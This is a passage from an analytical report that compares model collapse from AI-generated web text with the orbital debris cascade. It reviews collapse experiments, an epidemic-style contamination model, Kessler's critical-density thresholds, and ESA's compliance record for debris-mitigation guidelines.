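Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the OPT-125m experiment, using the 2023 preprint of Shumailov and colleagues' paper. Perplexity rose at first and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. In their view, this shows only that later models wrote text the first one would not have written, not that error grows without limit or that rare cases vanish. If they are right, the claim that rare things are lost first is supported more by the mathematics than by the language experiment usually cited for it.

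They also calculate how long total collapse would take in the simple sampling process described above. The expected number of generations grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so with a corpus as large as the public web, total collapse could take trillions of generations. Individual facts can disappear much sooner. If each generation replaces the last, a fact mentioned once has about a 37% chance of vanishing at the first step, regardless of the corpus's size.

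They forecast that average error will not rise catastrophically or grow without limit, because developers keep old data and are getting better at choosing new data. They expect models to lose some rare material, but do not know how much or how fast. Two of the four researchers, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation paper, so they are not neutral. Even so, the loss they expect is consistent with the faces that lost their glasses and with the finding that synthetic websites resemble one another more than human ones do.

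A loss of this kind is easy to miss. If a model's error doubled on the rarest 1% of texts and stayed the same on the rest, its average error would rise by only about 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that marginalised groups often bear much of the harm when rare material disappears. To detect such losses, an authority would therefore need developers to report results separately for small languages, dialects and obscure subjects.

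### Models that learn from one another

Many models write text for the web, so experiments in which a model learns only from its own output are somewhat artificial. Vu and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of OPT-350m, a slightly larger relative of the model in the Nature experiment. One learned to answer physics, chemistry and biology questions, another school mathematics, and the third school science. They retrained each copy over fifteen generations on different mixtures of original data and text pooled from all three.

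When half the training data came from the pool, the copies improved on subjects outside their own. In one case, a model's loss on another's subject fell from around 3 to around 2, the same as the specialist's. Each copy's output evidently carried some of what it had learned from data the others had never seen. The drawback was that the three performed more alike. In the accompanying theory, error stays bounded under fairly mild conditions as long as each model keeps using some original data. If the models use none, error grows with every generation.

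Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, ask which patterns of training on other models' output are safe. They draw the models as a network, with an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it. A stable source is either natural data or a model that never changes. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data.

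In one example, a model that learns only from itself collapses. A second model, which learns from both the first and a stable source, collapses too, because the errors it takes in from the first keep growing. Another model learns only from a model with stable sources, and it stays sound even though it never sees natural data directly. The proofs cover linear regression and, for very large samples, a broad class of statistical methods. Applied to the web, they suggest that the origins of synthetic text matter as well as its amount. A prolific model that trains only on its own output would be a worse source for other models than several models that each keep learning from human text.

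Models' answers can converge without any retraining. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated the internet with a pool of 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies. In each round, models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral read a random half of the posts and each wrote one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects, which the researchers added to the pool. After 60 rounds, the pool was 90% synthetic, and a measure of how much the three models' answers differed in meaning had fallen from over 20 to about 5.

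The models never changed, so this is closer to what happens when chatbots search the web before answering than to model collapse in the usual sense. It was seen on only one question, with very few human posts. But it means a developer could train on perfectly clean data and still sell a model that repeats recently published text from other models.

### Synthetic text made on purpose

Developers also choose to train on synthetic text. Vu and colleagues' survey includes Microsoft's Phi models, whose early versions were trained partly on synthetic "textbook" material. Phi-1.5's training data also included code and posts from programming forums, and Phi-2 added filtered Common Crawl pages. Microsoft described Phi-3's training data as a mixture of public web data and model-generated text.

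TinyStories consists entirely of model-written stories, and models with fewer than 10 million parameters can write coherent, simple English after training on them. Developers also use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". Wu and colleagues cite its success as evidence that a model can learn well from entirely synthetic answers.

These examples rule out the idea that any amount of model output harms training. They are much weaker evidence about contamination, in which synthetic text enters a training corpus unplanned. A developer who orders synthetic textbooks chooses their subjects and the model that writes them. The developer can also check samples, knows how much of the corpus they make up, and can remove them if they do not help. A developer who crawls the web knows little about the synthetic pages in the crawl. Someone else decided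 what those pages contain, perhaps to attract search traffic, and the model that wrote them may itself have learned from synthetic pages.

The aims differ as well. Collapse experiments usually score a model on how well it predicts the original data, so any departure from that data counts as damage, but a developer may want a departure. Vu and colleagues note that Microsoft used synthetic data to fill gaps in what the Phi corpus taught about mathematical reasoning. For that purpose, text unlike the average web page could be an improvement.

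A cap on the synthetic share of training data would restrict deliberate use of model output, which developers can measure and which often seems to help. It would do little to limit contamination unless developers could identify the synthetic pages in their crawls.

### Frontier models have kept improving

If contamination were already doing serious harm, the most advanced models might show it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure closely related to perplexity (lower is again better). Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. It is also relevant to contamination, because models take in most of their web text during pretraining.

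In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text, which OpenAI had kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second. A loss curve for Anthropic's models, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), also falls over time.

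Visokay and colleagues found that synthetic text had spread fastest since January 2025, and OpenAI's sharpest improvement came during that same period. This timing counts against predictions of rapid collapse. Contamination may still be affecting frontier models, but it has not made each one worse than the last.

Training on model output could still be doing damage that this record doesn't show. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and a model could become much better at predicting a company's software while getting worse at a minority dialect. Developers also curate their training data, so the figures are for models trained on selected text, not on the web as it stands. Nobody knows how far loss would have fallen if the web had contained no synthetic text.

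The acceleration may also have little to do with web data. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once around March 2026. gw does not claim to be certain but treats this as the default explanation. If it is right, the slow progress before 2026 is not evidence of contamination either.

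The record rules out only harm large enough to outweigh all the improvements from other sources, and only at a company that can afford to choose its data carefully. A smaller developer that trains on crawled pages with little curation might fare worse.

### Comparing old and new crawls

A more direct test would be to train two identical models, one on text crawled before late 2022 and the other on the same amount of recently crawled text. Neither the collapse experiments nor the frontier record provides this comparison. In the experiments, researchers produce the synthetic text themselves and decide how much to add. The models in OpenAI's record differ in size and method as well as in data.

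The newer model would know about recent events, so the test should use human writing from both periods. Since 2022, some sites have also blocked crawlers and people have written less on others, which could affect the results. Researchers could train a third model on the recent crawl, without the pages a detector flagged, to help separate these changes from the effect of synthetic text. Any gap between that model and the one trained on the full recent crawl would be evidence about this effect, but would probably understate it because detectors miss many synthetic pages. Researchers could start with small models, using the older snapshots that Common Crawl still holds.

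## Checking for a tipping point

A tipping point is a level beyond which a pollutant keeps building up even if nobody adds more of it. Donald Kessler has calculated such thresholds for orbit since 1991, and a researcher proposed one for synthetic text in 2026. Both methods count how many new pieces of the pollutant one piece leads to before it disappears. If the average is above 1, each generation has more pieces than the last.

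### Kessler's critical density

In orbit, a case is a catastrophic collision, one that breaks a satellite up completely. The calculation uses five quantities, which Krisko, Opiela and Kessler, in *The Critical Density Theory in LEO as Analyzed by EVOLVE 4.0*, define for a single band of altitudes:

- S is the number of objects per cubic kilometre.
- V is their average speed relative to one another.
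- σ is the average collision cross-section, the target area that one object presents to another.
- N₀ is the number of trackable fragments from one break-up that could each cause another catastrophic collision.
- τ is the average time that the cloud of fragments stays in the band before drag removes it.

A fragment sweeps through a volume of σV every second, and that volume contains SσV objects on average. Over a lifetime of τ, one fragment therefore causes SσVτ collisions on average, and the N₀ fragments from one break-up cause N₀ times as many. Collisions sustain themselves once that number reaches 1:

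SσVN₀τ = 1, so S = 1 / (σVN₀τ)

*Collisional Cascading* (Kessler, 1991) gives values for an altitude of 1,000 km. The speed V is 7.5 km per second, σ is 10 square metres and N₀ is 160. About half the fragments go into higher orbits, where they last 700 years on average, and half into lower ones, where they last 174, so the average lifetime τ is 437 years. One fragment sweeps through about 2,370 cubic kilometres a year, so 160 fragments sweep through about 165 million cubic kilometres in 437 years. The critical density is one object in that volume, or about 410 objects in a band 100 km deep.

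Kessler concluded that much of the region above 900 km was already past its critical density. He expected the amount of debris to grow slowly, with about one collision every 10 to 20 years if nobody added anything more to the unstable regions.

### Levelling off or growing without limit

In his 1991 calculation, Kessler counted every catalogued object and assumed that half were fragments. Applied this way, the formula gives the density above which collisions add fragments faster than drag removes them. That growth can still level off, so later work split the calculation into an unstable threshold and a runaway threshold. Both are limits on the number of intact objects (satellites and rocket stages).

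Suppose the fragments from one break-up cause x further break-ups. Those cause x² more, and so on. As long as x is below 1, the total number of break-ups, including the first, is 1 / (1 − x). The total is two at x = 0.5 and ten at x = 0.9, and it has no limit at x = 1.

Wu, in *A Framework for Space Safety Analysis*, retraces Kessler's equation for the level at which fragments settle:

fragment density = S²σᵢVN₀τ / (1 − SσfVN₀τ)

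S now counts only intact objects. The cross-section σᵢ applies to collisions between two intact objects, and σf to collisions between an intact object and a fragment. The numerator is the supply of fragments from collisions between intact objects, and the denominator is 1 − x. The runaway threshold is the density at which x reaches 1 and the fraction becomes infinite.

The unstable threshold is lower. It is the density at which the settling level equals the number of fragments already in orbit, so that any higher density makes fragments increase. If there are k intact objects for every dangerous fragment, then:

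unstable threshold = runaway threshold × σf / (σf + kσᵢ)

Lewis and Kessler's *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* uses 18 square metres for σf, 60 for σᵢ and 2 for k for the 2025 population. The unstable threshold is then 13% of the runaway one, so fragments start to increase at a much smaller population than the one at which they could increase without limit.

Both thresholds assume that operators replace the satellites they lose, which keeps the number of intact objects constant. Without replacements, collisions would eventually destroy the large objects and the amount of debris would stop growing, although Kessler warned that by then the debris would probably make space too dangerous to use.

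### Where low Earth orbit stands

N₀ used to be the least certain input, because for years the only break-up in orbit with suitable data was an American anti-satellite test in 1985. Lewis and Kessler added data from the satellite that China destroyed in 2007, the two that collided in 2009 and a newer laboratory test. At 10 km per second, a fragment can destroy a satellite up to 1,250 times its mass, so about 0.6 kg is enough to break up a 750 kg satellite.

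The number of such fragments ranged from 25 for Iridium 33 to 145 for the newer laboratory target. Lewis and Kessler give a median of 112 fragments per break-up. They appear to have left out an older laboratory test in the same table, since the median of all six cases is about 104. Using 104 would raise the thresholds by only 8%.

They then counted the intact objects in orbit in March 2025. The count exceeded the unstable threshold at all altitudes between 420 and 1,000 km. It exceeded the runaway threshold at nearly all altitudes between 520 and 1,000 km, though only by a small margin below 620 km. In an earlier paper, Kessler and Anz-Meador had put the runaway region at 800 to 970 km, using the February 1999 catalogue. The thresholds barely changed between the two studies, and the region grew because operators launched thousands of satellites.

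"Runaway" means that the number of fragments would become infinite after an infinite time. It doesn't predict a date. The thresholds are also approximate. Krisko and colleagues checked the earlier ones against a detailed NASA simulation covering 1,000 years. When they kept the number of intact objects at about its 2001 level, the number of fragments grew without limit. At three-quarters of that level, it levelled off. But when they put the simulation's values into the formulas, the formulas showed no runaway region at all. The two methods agreed only to within a factor of ten.

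The same simulations show that the number of objects alone is not always a reliable guide to whether a population will have runaway growth. A population of 2,915 intact objects had runaway growth at most altitudes. A second population averaged 3,500 intact objects but had runaway growth only at high altitudes, because its rocket stages left orbit promptly and the remaining objects were smaller.

Another complication is that Lewis and Kessler left avoidance manoeuvres out of the calculation, partly because radar cannot track every fragment that could destroy a satellite. Lewis has since written that this omission probably made the 2025 result too pessimistic, because much of the population was Starlink satellites, which can manoeuvre.

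### Planned constellations and long projections

*Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026) corrects for this and calculates how large each of 16 constellations could become before its own satellites pushed it over a threshold. Most of the assumptions favour the operators: each constellation occupies an otherwise empty orbit, avoidance manoeuvres prevent 99% of collisions, and only 1% of satellites fail.

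Six constellations may still exceed the runaway threshold, including SpaceX's planned million orbital data centres and China's Guowang network. Three more exceed only the unstable threshold, and seven stay below both. For some of the six, the result depends on how Lewis filled gaps in the plans. One company's 88,000 data-centre satellites exceed only the unstable threshold if they are as small as its first one, but narrowly exceed the runaway threshold if they have twice its mass and area. Another constellation exceeds the runaway threshold only if its 10 kg satellites have no engines.

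A limit on the number of satellites would be a poor substitute for this test. Eutelsat Next, with 528 satellites, exceeds the unstable threshold, while a Starlink service with 15,000 larger satellites exceeds neither threshold. At 1,800 km, where drag is extremely weak, Lewis puts both thresholds below eight satellites. Wu adds that when satellites occupy several altitude bands, the critical total depends on how operators divide them among the bands, because fragments from a high band fall through the lower ones.

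Space agencies also simulate future debris. ESA ran two scenarios a hundred times each, starting from the objects in orbit in January 2025 and continuing for 200 years. In the first scenario, nobody launches anything after 2025 and explosions die out within 18 years. Debris is still likely to increase, because objects already in orbit keep colliding. ESA's risk index multiplies an object's chance of a catastrophic collision by the danger that the fragments would pose to working satellites. Inactive objects account for 96% of the current index, and rocket stages alone for 65%.

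The second scenario continues recent trends in launches, explosions and disposal, including a success rate of only 15% for disposing of payloads outside constellations. Collisions then increase exponentially, and the risk index reaches four times ESA's target. The target is the risk that 2014 launch traffic would have produced if operators had removed 90% of satellites within 25 years. ESA acknowledges that any such target is subjective. The growth in the scenario without launches does not depend on the choice of target, and it is the clearest sign that debris can create more debris through collisions.

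These thresholds describe averages, but collisions are random. *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (Behera, Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) proves that chance alone can start a cascade in a simple model of orbit close to its threshold. An unlucky run of collisions leaves more fragments, which make later collisions more likely. The number of working satellites can look steady while this happens.

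The proof assumes that each destroyed satellite yields one dangerous fragment, but the measured figure is about a hundred. Real break-ups release fragments in bursts, so the assumption probably understates how much chance matters. Behera and colleagues do not estimate how likely a cascade is in the actual orbit. Their result is a reason to keep a margin below the threshold, but it does not establish how wide that margin should be.

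### An epidemic model of synthetic text

In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, Wang (2026) looks for a similar threshold by treating synthetic text as an infection. Wang models two populations, training corpora and language models. A contaminated language model infects a corpus when its output enters the corpus, and a contaminated corpus infects the language models trained on it. Filtering can clean a corpus and retraining can clean a language model, but both can become contaminated again.

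A corpus counts as contaminated when its share of synthetic text is high enough to make models trained on it measurably worse. Wang does not say what share that is. The table lists the baseline rates.

| Symbol | What happens | Rate per month | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| β_D | Contaminated models contaminate corpora | 0.216 | Six prevalence figures, the last one extrapolated |
| β_M | Contaminated corpora contaminate models | 0.340 | Estimates of how often developers retrain and how much web data they use |
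| γ_D | Developers or platforms detect and remove synthetic text | 0.099 | Estimates of detector accuracy and of how many platforms use detectors |
| γ_M | Developers retrain models on clean data | 0.060 | Estimate without a stated derivation |
| μ_D | Corpora go out of use | 0.020 | Estimate without a stated derivation |
| μ_M | Developers retire models | 0.030 | Estimate without a stated derivation |

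Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R0, for the number of new infections that one infection causes in a clean population. In Wang's model:

R0 = √[β_Dβ_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M))]

R0 = √[0.216 × 0.340 / (0.119 × 0.090)] = √6.86 = 2.62

The 6.86 under the root is the number of models that one contaminated model contaminates through the corpora that take in its output. Wang takes the square root because contamination passes between models in two steps, from model to corpus and from corpus to model. As with x in orbit, contamination spreads if the result is above 1.

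The formula also shows how much cleaning would stop the spread. If only γ_D changes, R0 reaches 1 when (γ_D + 0.020) × 0.090 equals 0.216 × 0.340. That requires γ_D to rise from 0.099 to about 0.80 a month, an eightfold increase. Wang obtained the original figure by multiplying the share of synthetic text a detector catches, 85%, by the share of platforms assumed to use one, 12%. By the same calculation, a rate of 0.80 would require about 94% of platforms to use such a detector.

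Bringing R0 below 1 is easier when several rates are changed at once. Wang tested six policies separately, and two brought R0 below 1. One combined watermarks with filtering, and the other had about 63% of the system use clean data.

### How much weight the 2.62 can bear

Wang calls these figures illustrative. An optimistic set of inputs gives an R0 of 1.10, and a pessimistic set gives 6.63. When Wang drew inputs at random from broad ranges, R0 was above 1 in 98.2% of cases, but that percentage depends on the ranges chosen and is not a measured probability.

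The prevalence figures used for β_D look too high. They rise from 5% of web text in January 2023 to 74% in April 2025, and Wang labels the last figure a projection from the earlier ones. Visokay and colleagues measured less than a third of that share 16 months later.

A larger problem is that Wang calculates β_D by adding the monthly growth rate of prevalence to γ_D and μ_D. Whenever prevalence is growing, β_D therefore exceeds the rate at which corpora become clean or go out of use, which pushes R0 up. Even if prevalence were not growing, the method would give an R0 of 1.94.

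Wang's own equations allow a more consistent estimate. When contamination is still rare, its monthly growth rate g satisfies:

(g + γ_D + μ_D)(g + γ_M + μ_M) = β_Dβ_M

With no growth, this gives an R0 of exactly 1, as it should. The stock that Visokay and colleagues measured grew from about 15.5% to 23.6% in a year, or about 3.5% a month. With that growth rate and the same cleaning and replacement rates, R0 is about 1.3. The removal rate needed to stop the spread falls from 0.80 a month to about 0.19.

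That estimate is only a rough check, because a share of pages is not the same as a share of contaminated corpora, and the other inputs are still guesses. But a regulator who set a legal filtering target based on the 2.62 figure could be requiring four times as much removal as is necessary under the same model.

The equations also assume that every model has an equal influence on the corpora. Wang tested this assumption with a simulated network of 100 corpora and 50 models. When most models and corpora were connected, the equations explained about 97% of the variation in the simulation. When a fifth of the models had ten times the traffic of the others, the figure fell to 29%. A few popular chatbots probably write much of the synthetic text online, so the second case is closer to reality.

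### Repeated training on mixed text

Wang also trained chains of real models, using GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each generation was a fresh copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on 2,000 passages, some from the previous generation's output and the rest newly sampled from Wikipedia. The table gives perplexity on unseen Wikipedia text. The first model, trained only on real text, scored 33.5.

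| Synthetic share of training text | Perplexity after seven more generations | Excess over real text, first of the seven | Excess over real text, last of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | – | – |
| 25% | 34.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 35.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 38.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 126.9 | 15.5 | 93.5 |

With wholly synthetic text, perplexity almost quadrupled. The output also became more repetitive, as the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.68 to 0.38. With half real text, perplexity rose by only about 7%. In a repeat using Shakespeare's plays, perplexity followed the same pattern, rising from 33.7 to 220.8 with wholly synthetic text but only to 37.6 with half real text.

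In the mixed chains, most of the damage came in the first of the seven generations, and later ones added little. In the wholly synthetic chain, more than four-fifths of the damage came after the first generation, because each model inherited the previous one's errors and nothing corrected them. Adding new human text in every generation evidently prevented most of this compounding, much as keeping old data did in the accumulation experiments.

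Statistical tests suggested that the mixed chains were still slowly getting worse rather than levelling off, though seven generations are too few to tell where this would lead. The steep change comes somewhere between 75% and 100% synthetic text, but Wang does not claim to have located a threshold. Such a threshold would concern harm to a model. The experiments did not measure R0, which concerns the spread of contamination from one model or corpus to another.

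Wang also checked whether learning from several models is safer than learning from one. When all the text was synthetic, using five models instead of one reduced the excess perplexity from 87.6 to 85.6, which could be due to chance. When half the text was synthetic, there was no detectable difference. The share of human text mattered far more than the number of models.

### Bounded spread and endless growth

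In Wang's model, contamination levels off even when R0 is above 1, rather than growing in a runaway cascade. With the baseline rates, it settles at about 28 of 250 corpora and 19 of 100 models. Those figures assume that cleaned corpora and models are permanently immune. If they lose immunity at 5% a month, as in the version Wang recommends, the same equations give steady levels of about 63 corpora and 36 models.

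Contamination has to level off because each corpus can be contaminated only once. The synthetic share of the web is also limited, since it cannot exceed 100%. In Kessler's model, the number of fragments has no such limit because operators keep launching satellites for them to hit. An R0 above 1 therefore resembles the unstable threshold, above which fragments rise to a higher level and settle, more than the runaway threshold.

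Contamination can do increasing harm even after it stops spreading. If every corpus became wholly synthetic, contamination could spread no further, but models could keep getting worse, as in the last row of the GPT-2 table. The level at which contamination settles matters more to a regulator than whether it settles.

A deeper difference is that in Wang's equations only contaminated models contaminate corpora, whereas on the real web a model trained entirely on human writing also produces synthetic text. In the equations, contamination therefore dies out once R0 falls below 1. But the first version of ChatGPT was trained on a web written almost entirely by humans, and people still filled pages with its output. Clean models would keep adding synthetic text to the web for as long as people chose to publish it.

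The growth that Visokay and colleagues measured could therefore come entirely from more people using chatbots, and not from contamination. An R0 calculated from that growth would still be above 1. The equivalent error for space debris would be to count new launches as fragments from earlier collisions.

The table sets the two cases side by side.

| | Debris in orbit | Synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
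| How one case causes another | A fragment hits a satellite | Someone publishes a model's output and a developer trains on it |
| What removes it | Atmospheric drag | Filtering, retraining and replacement of old data |
| Basis of the threshold | Tracked orbits, measured break-ups and physical laws | Prevalence figures and estimates of human behaviour |
| Growth above the threshold | Levels off above the unstable threshold, continues above the runaway one | Levels off |
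| If people stop adding more | ESA expects debris to keep increasing | Synthetic text stops increasing |

The last row is the most direct test of whether a pollutant multiplies by itself. Debris fragments collide without anyone acting, but AI-written text builds up through training only if someone generates it, publishes it and trains a model on it each time. Wang's equations imply that if everyone stopped publishing model output, the number of contaminated corpora would halve in about six months. If nobody filtered anything either, ordinary turnover would halve it in about three years. Both times depend on Wang's guesses, but the prediction that the number would fall does not.

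Automation could weaken this contrast. A company can already set up software that writes pages, publishes them and collects new text for training, without anyone approving each step. Chatbots that search the web also read one another's output without retraining, as in the simulation where models discussed Bitcoin. Such systems could add text very quickly, but their owners still pay to run them and can switch them off, which no one can do with a cloud of debris fragments.

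The orbital threshold is useful because a regulator can calculate from a licence application whether a constellation would exceed it, and refuse the licence if so. Nobody has a comparable number for text. The GPT-2 results give no sign of a level below which synthetic text is harmless, or of a point at which reducing it becomes useless. A rule that reduces the inflow should therefore help a little at any level, whereas in the most crowded orbits even a complete halt to launches would come too late.

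## Learning from debris rules and their compliance record

A regulator can set rules for polluters even without a threshold to aim at. The main debris rules set out what operators should do with each satellite and rocket stage, without capping the number of objects in orbit. ESA has published yearly compliance figures since 2017, so anyone considering similar rules for synthetic text can see which debris rules operators followed and look for the reasons.

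### From 25 years to five

In 1993 four space agencies founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) to share research, and nine more have joined since. Its *Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee space debris mitigation guidelines* (2002) became the starting point for national laws and technical standards. The IADC drew most of its recommendations from existing practices, emphasized cost-effectiveness, and published only what all its members could accept.

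Under the best-known guideline, the 25-year limit, an operator who has finished with a satellite in low Earth orbit should bring it down or leave it where drag will do so within 25 years. The IADC judged 25 years "reasonable and appropriate" after studying how the time dead objects stay in orbit affects collision rates.

In 2007 the UN General Assembly endorsed a version of these guidelines, which the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs later published as *Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines* (2010). They are voluntary and allow exceptions. Operators should avoid the "long-term presence" of dead objects in low orbit, but the guidelines do not say how many years count as "long-term". The UN committee responsible wanted general guidelines that more countries would accept. It got them, but nobody can check whether an operator has complied without looking up the IADC's number.

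The same committee, which by then had 92 member states, adopted 21 broader guidelines in 2019 after more than eight years of work, according to the United Nations Information Service (2019). UNOOSA's *Guidelines for the Long-term Sustainability of Outer Space Activities* (2021) describes orbit as a finite resource and recommends that states supervise their operators and share data on debris. These guidelines are voluntary too. Agencies, companies and campaign groups have since added many more. *A Party for Everyone?* (2024), by the European space-policy institute ESPI, compares 15 international documents and finds more agreement on goals and principles than on concrete measures.

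Binding limits came from bodies with power over particular satellites. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites that use radio, cut the limit to five years, writing that it was "no longer sustainable to leave satellites in LEO to deorbit over decades". In its announcement, carried by SpaceNews, the FCC called this the first concrete rule on the subject and gave companies two years to adapt. The rule requires satellites that will fall back without active steering to do so as soon as practicable, and within five years at most (Federal Register, 2024).

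ESA adopted its own five-year limit in 2023 and also required that a dead satellite's total chance of hitting anything larger than 1 cm before it falls stay below 1 in 1,000. These rules bind only ESA's own projects. The worldwide guideline has changed less. In its latest revision, the IADC (2025) asks that dead satellites' time in orbit be "as short as practicable" but keeps 25 years as the maximum. It also asks that at least 90% of disposals succeed, with a goal of 99%.

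### The four duties

The IADC guidelines contain four duties: release nothing, prevent break-ups, dispose of objects after the mission, and avoid collisions.

One debris rule is to release nothing in orbit. In the early decades of spaceflight, designers let satellites and rockets shed sensor covers and other parts there. UNOOSA credits better design with reducing this debris, and ESA finds that newer launchers release fewer objects, although some still drop large ones.

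The debris guidelines call for operators to prevent break-ups. Fuel left in a dead rocket stage can explode years later, and so can a charged battery. Operators prevent this by passivation, which means burning or venting leftover fuel, discharging batteries and relieving pressure in tanks. Several second stages of the American Delta rocket broke up before operators began burning off the remaining fuel in 1981. Europe's Ariane programme introduced passivation in 1990. Both changes came well before the guidelines.

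Break-ups have not become rarer overall. ESA counts an average of 9.8 non-deliberate break-ups a year over the past two decades, compared with 9.3 a year since the space age began. A steady rate may still be an improvement, since operators now launch far more objects, but the IADC considers the number of explosions incompatible with limiting debris.

Destroying a satellite on purpose also goes against the guidelines. China's space agency was already a member of the IADC when China carried out its 2007 anti-satellite test. A later Russian test destroyed Kosmos 1408, and enough of the debris fell back in 2022 to cause a spike in ESA's re-entry figures. The voluntary guidelines evidently did not stop governments that had military reasons to ignore them.

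**Dispose of objects after the mission.** In low Earth orbit, an operator can steer an object into the atmosphere or lower it until drag finishes the job. In geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, there is no drag to help. Satellites there circle once a day and so stay above the same point on the equator, which makes the orbit valuable for communications. A retiring satellite has to climb out of the way, and the IADC gives a formula for the minimum climb:

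minimum climb = 235 km + 1,000 × C × A/m

The 235 km is a protected zone of 200 km plus a margin of 35 km, which is needed because the gravity of the Sun, the Moon and the uneven Earth can pull the satellite back down. In the other term, which allows for the pressure of sunlight, A/m is the satellite's area in square metres divided by its mass in kilograms, and C depends on how its surface responds to light. For a satellite with C = 1.3 and A/m = 0.02, the sunlight term is 26 km and the minimum climb is 261 km.

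Operators should estimate the risk of collision when they design a mission. If tracking data later show another object coming too close, they should consider moving the satellite.

### What ESA can observe

Disposal is the easiest of these duties to check from the ground. Venting fuel and avoiding another object can both look like ordinary orbit adjustments, so ESA does not try to measure compliance with passivation or collision avoidance. A satellite can count as properly disposed of even if its tanks are still full.

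To measure disposal, ESA first works out when each satellite retired. If the satellite can manoeuvre, ESA waits for a full calendar year without manoeuvres. If it cannot, ESA estimates its mission length from similar satellites. ESA then simulates how long drag will take to bring the object down. The Sun's activity swells and shrinks the upper atmosphere over an 11-year cycle, so for borderline cases ESA repeats the simulation from different points in the cycle and usually takes the median.

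ESA prefers this method to asking the owners, who may not answer. The results are still estimates, and an object can change category from one yearly report to the next. ESA deliberately leaves out who owns each object, so the record shows how operators behave as a group but puts no pressure on any one of them.

### How many satellites and rockets comply

ESA's May 2026 report covers payloads (satellites and other objects launched to do a job) separately from rocket stages. Among payloads under 1,000 kg that ended their missions in low Earth orbit since 2020, 86% to 99%, depending on mass class, were in orbits that already met the 25-year limit. Among heavier payloads, only 57% will be gone within 25 years.

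The 57% includes heavy satellites that their operators brought down deliberately, while the 86% to 99% covers only those in orbits that were low enough anyway. The table separates the two groups by adding up ESA's more detailed categories, so its figures differ slightly from the headline ones.

| Payload mass | Orbit already met the 25-year limit | Met it through a disposal manoeuvre | Missed the 25-year limit | Missed a five-year limit |
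|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 0% | 1% | 8% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 87% | under 1% | 12% | 33% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 91% | 1% | 8% | 12% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 41% | 15% | 43% | 59% |

The manoeuvre column includes every controlled re-entry, in which the operator steers an object down to a chosen area. Some of those satellites may already have been in orbits low enough to comply without a manoeuvre, so the column probably overstates how many needed one.

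Rocket stages have improved more clearly. Among those that finished their work in low Earth orbit, the share making controlled re-entries rose from 10% to over 65% in a decade. This share is apparently measured by mass, since ESA gives the figure while discussing mass. Depending on the year, 60% to 90% of the mass of these stages ended up in orbits that met the 25-year limit.

In geostationary orbit, operators tried to move 85% to 100% of retiring payloads each year over the past decade. They succeeded with 70% to 90%, and the trend was upward except in 2015 and 2022.

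### Obedience and convenience

A rule can have high compliance without changing anyone's behaviour. Most of the lighter satellites in the table met the 25-year limit because of where they flew. ESA puts this natural compliance at almost 90% for constellations, which account for most of the satellites between 100 and 1,000 kg. Operators have commercial reasons to fly constellations low, since a low orbit takes less energy to reach and shortens communication delays. Many would probably have chosen the same orbits without any guideline.

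Constellation operators have also done more than the limit requires. About half of the payloads between 100 and 1,000 kg made a disposal manoeuvre even though their orbits already complied. The IADC notes that many constellation operators remove dead satellites within weeks or months. Self-interest is a likely reason, because a dead satellite left in a constellation endangers the company's own working satellites first.

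Satellites too high to fall out of orbit on their own are a better test of compliance. Over the past decade, operators tried to bring down between 20% and 85% of these satellites, depending on the year, and between 5% and 85% met the 25-year limit. The trend is upward, but constellations again account for part of it. When one company began bringing down an old communications constellation in 2018, the effect was visible in ESA's worldwide figures. For payloads outside constellations, ESA assumes in its projections the 15% success rate mentioned earlier, which is based on satellites that retired in 2017 or later.

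The strongest evidence that operators follow disposal rules comes from geostationary orbit. A satellite there complies only if its operator deliberately raises it out of the orbit, which uses fuel that could have kept it working longer. Operators still succeed in most cases. They share an interest in keeping a narrow and valuable orbit clear, so the guideline may work partly by specifying what to do about a problem they already want to solve.

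### Why ESA calls compliance insufficient

The number of abandoned satellites can rise even as the compliance rate improves. Suppose 1,000 satellites retire in one year and 80% leave orbit on time, and some years later 4,000 retire and 90% leave on time. The number left behind each year would double from 200 to 400. Launches are growing fast enough for this to matter, with more than 4,000 new payloads in 2025.

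The failures are also concentrated among the objects that can do the most damage. Counting satellites treats a 5 kg satellite the same as a 5,000 kg one, though the heavier one would leave far more debris if something hit it. The table shows that operators of satellites over 1,000 kg miss the 25-year limit in more than 40% of cases.

The 25-year limit itself is also weak. A satellite that takes 25 years to fall can be hit for five times as long as one that takes five. ESA states that neither the limit nor the usual target of 90% successful disposal can by itself reduce the amount of debris in the long run. It wants the success rate to approach 100%, because its projections show debris increasing even without new launches.

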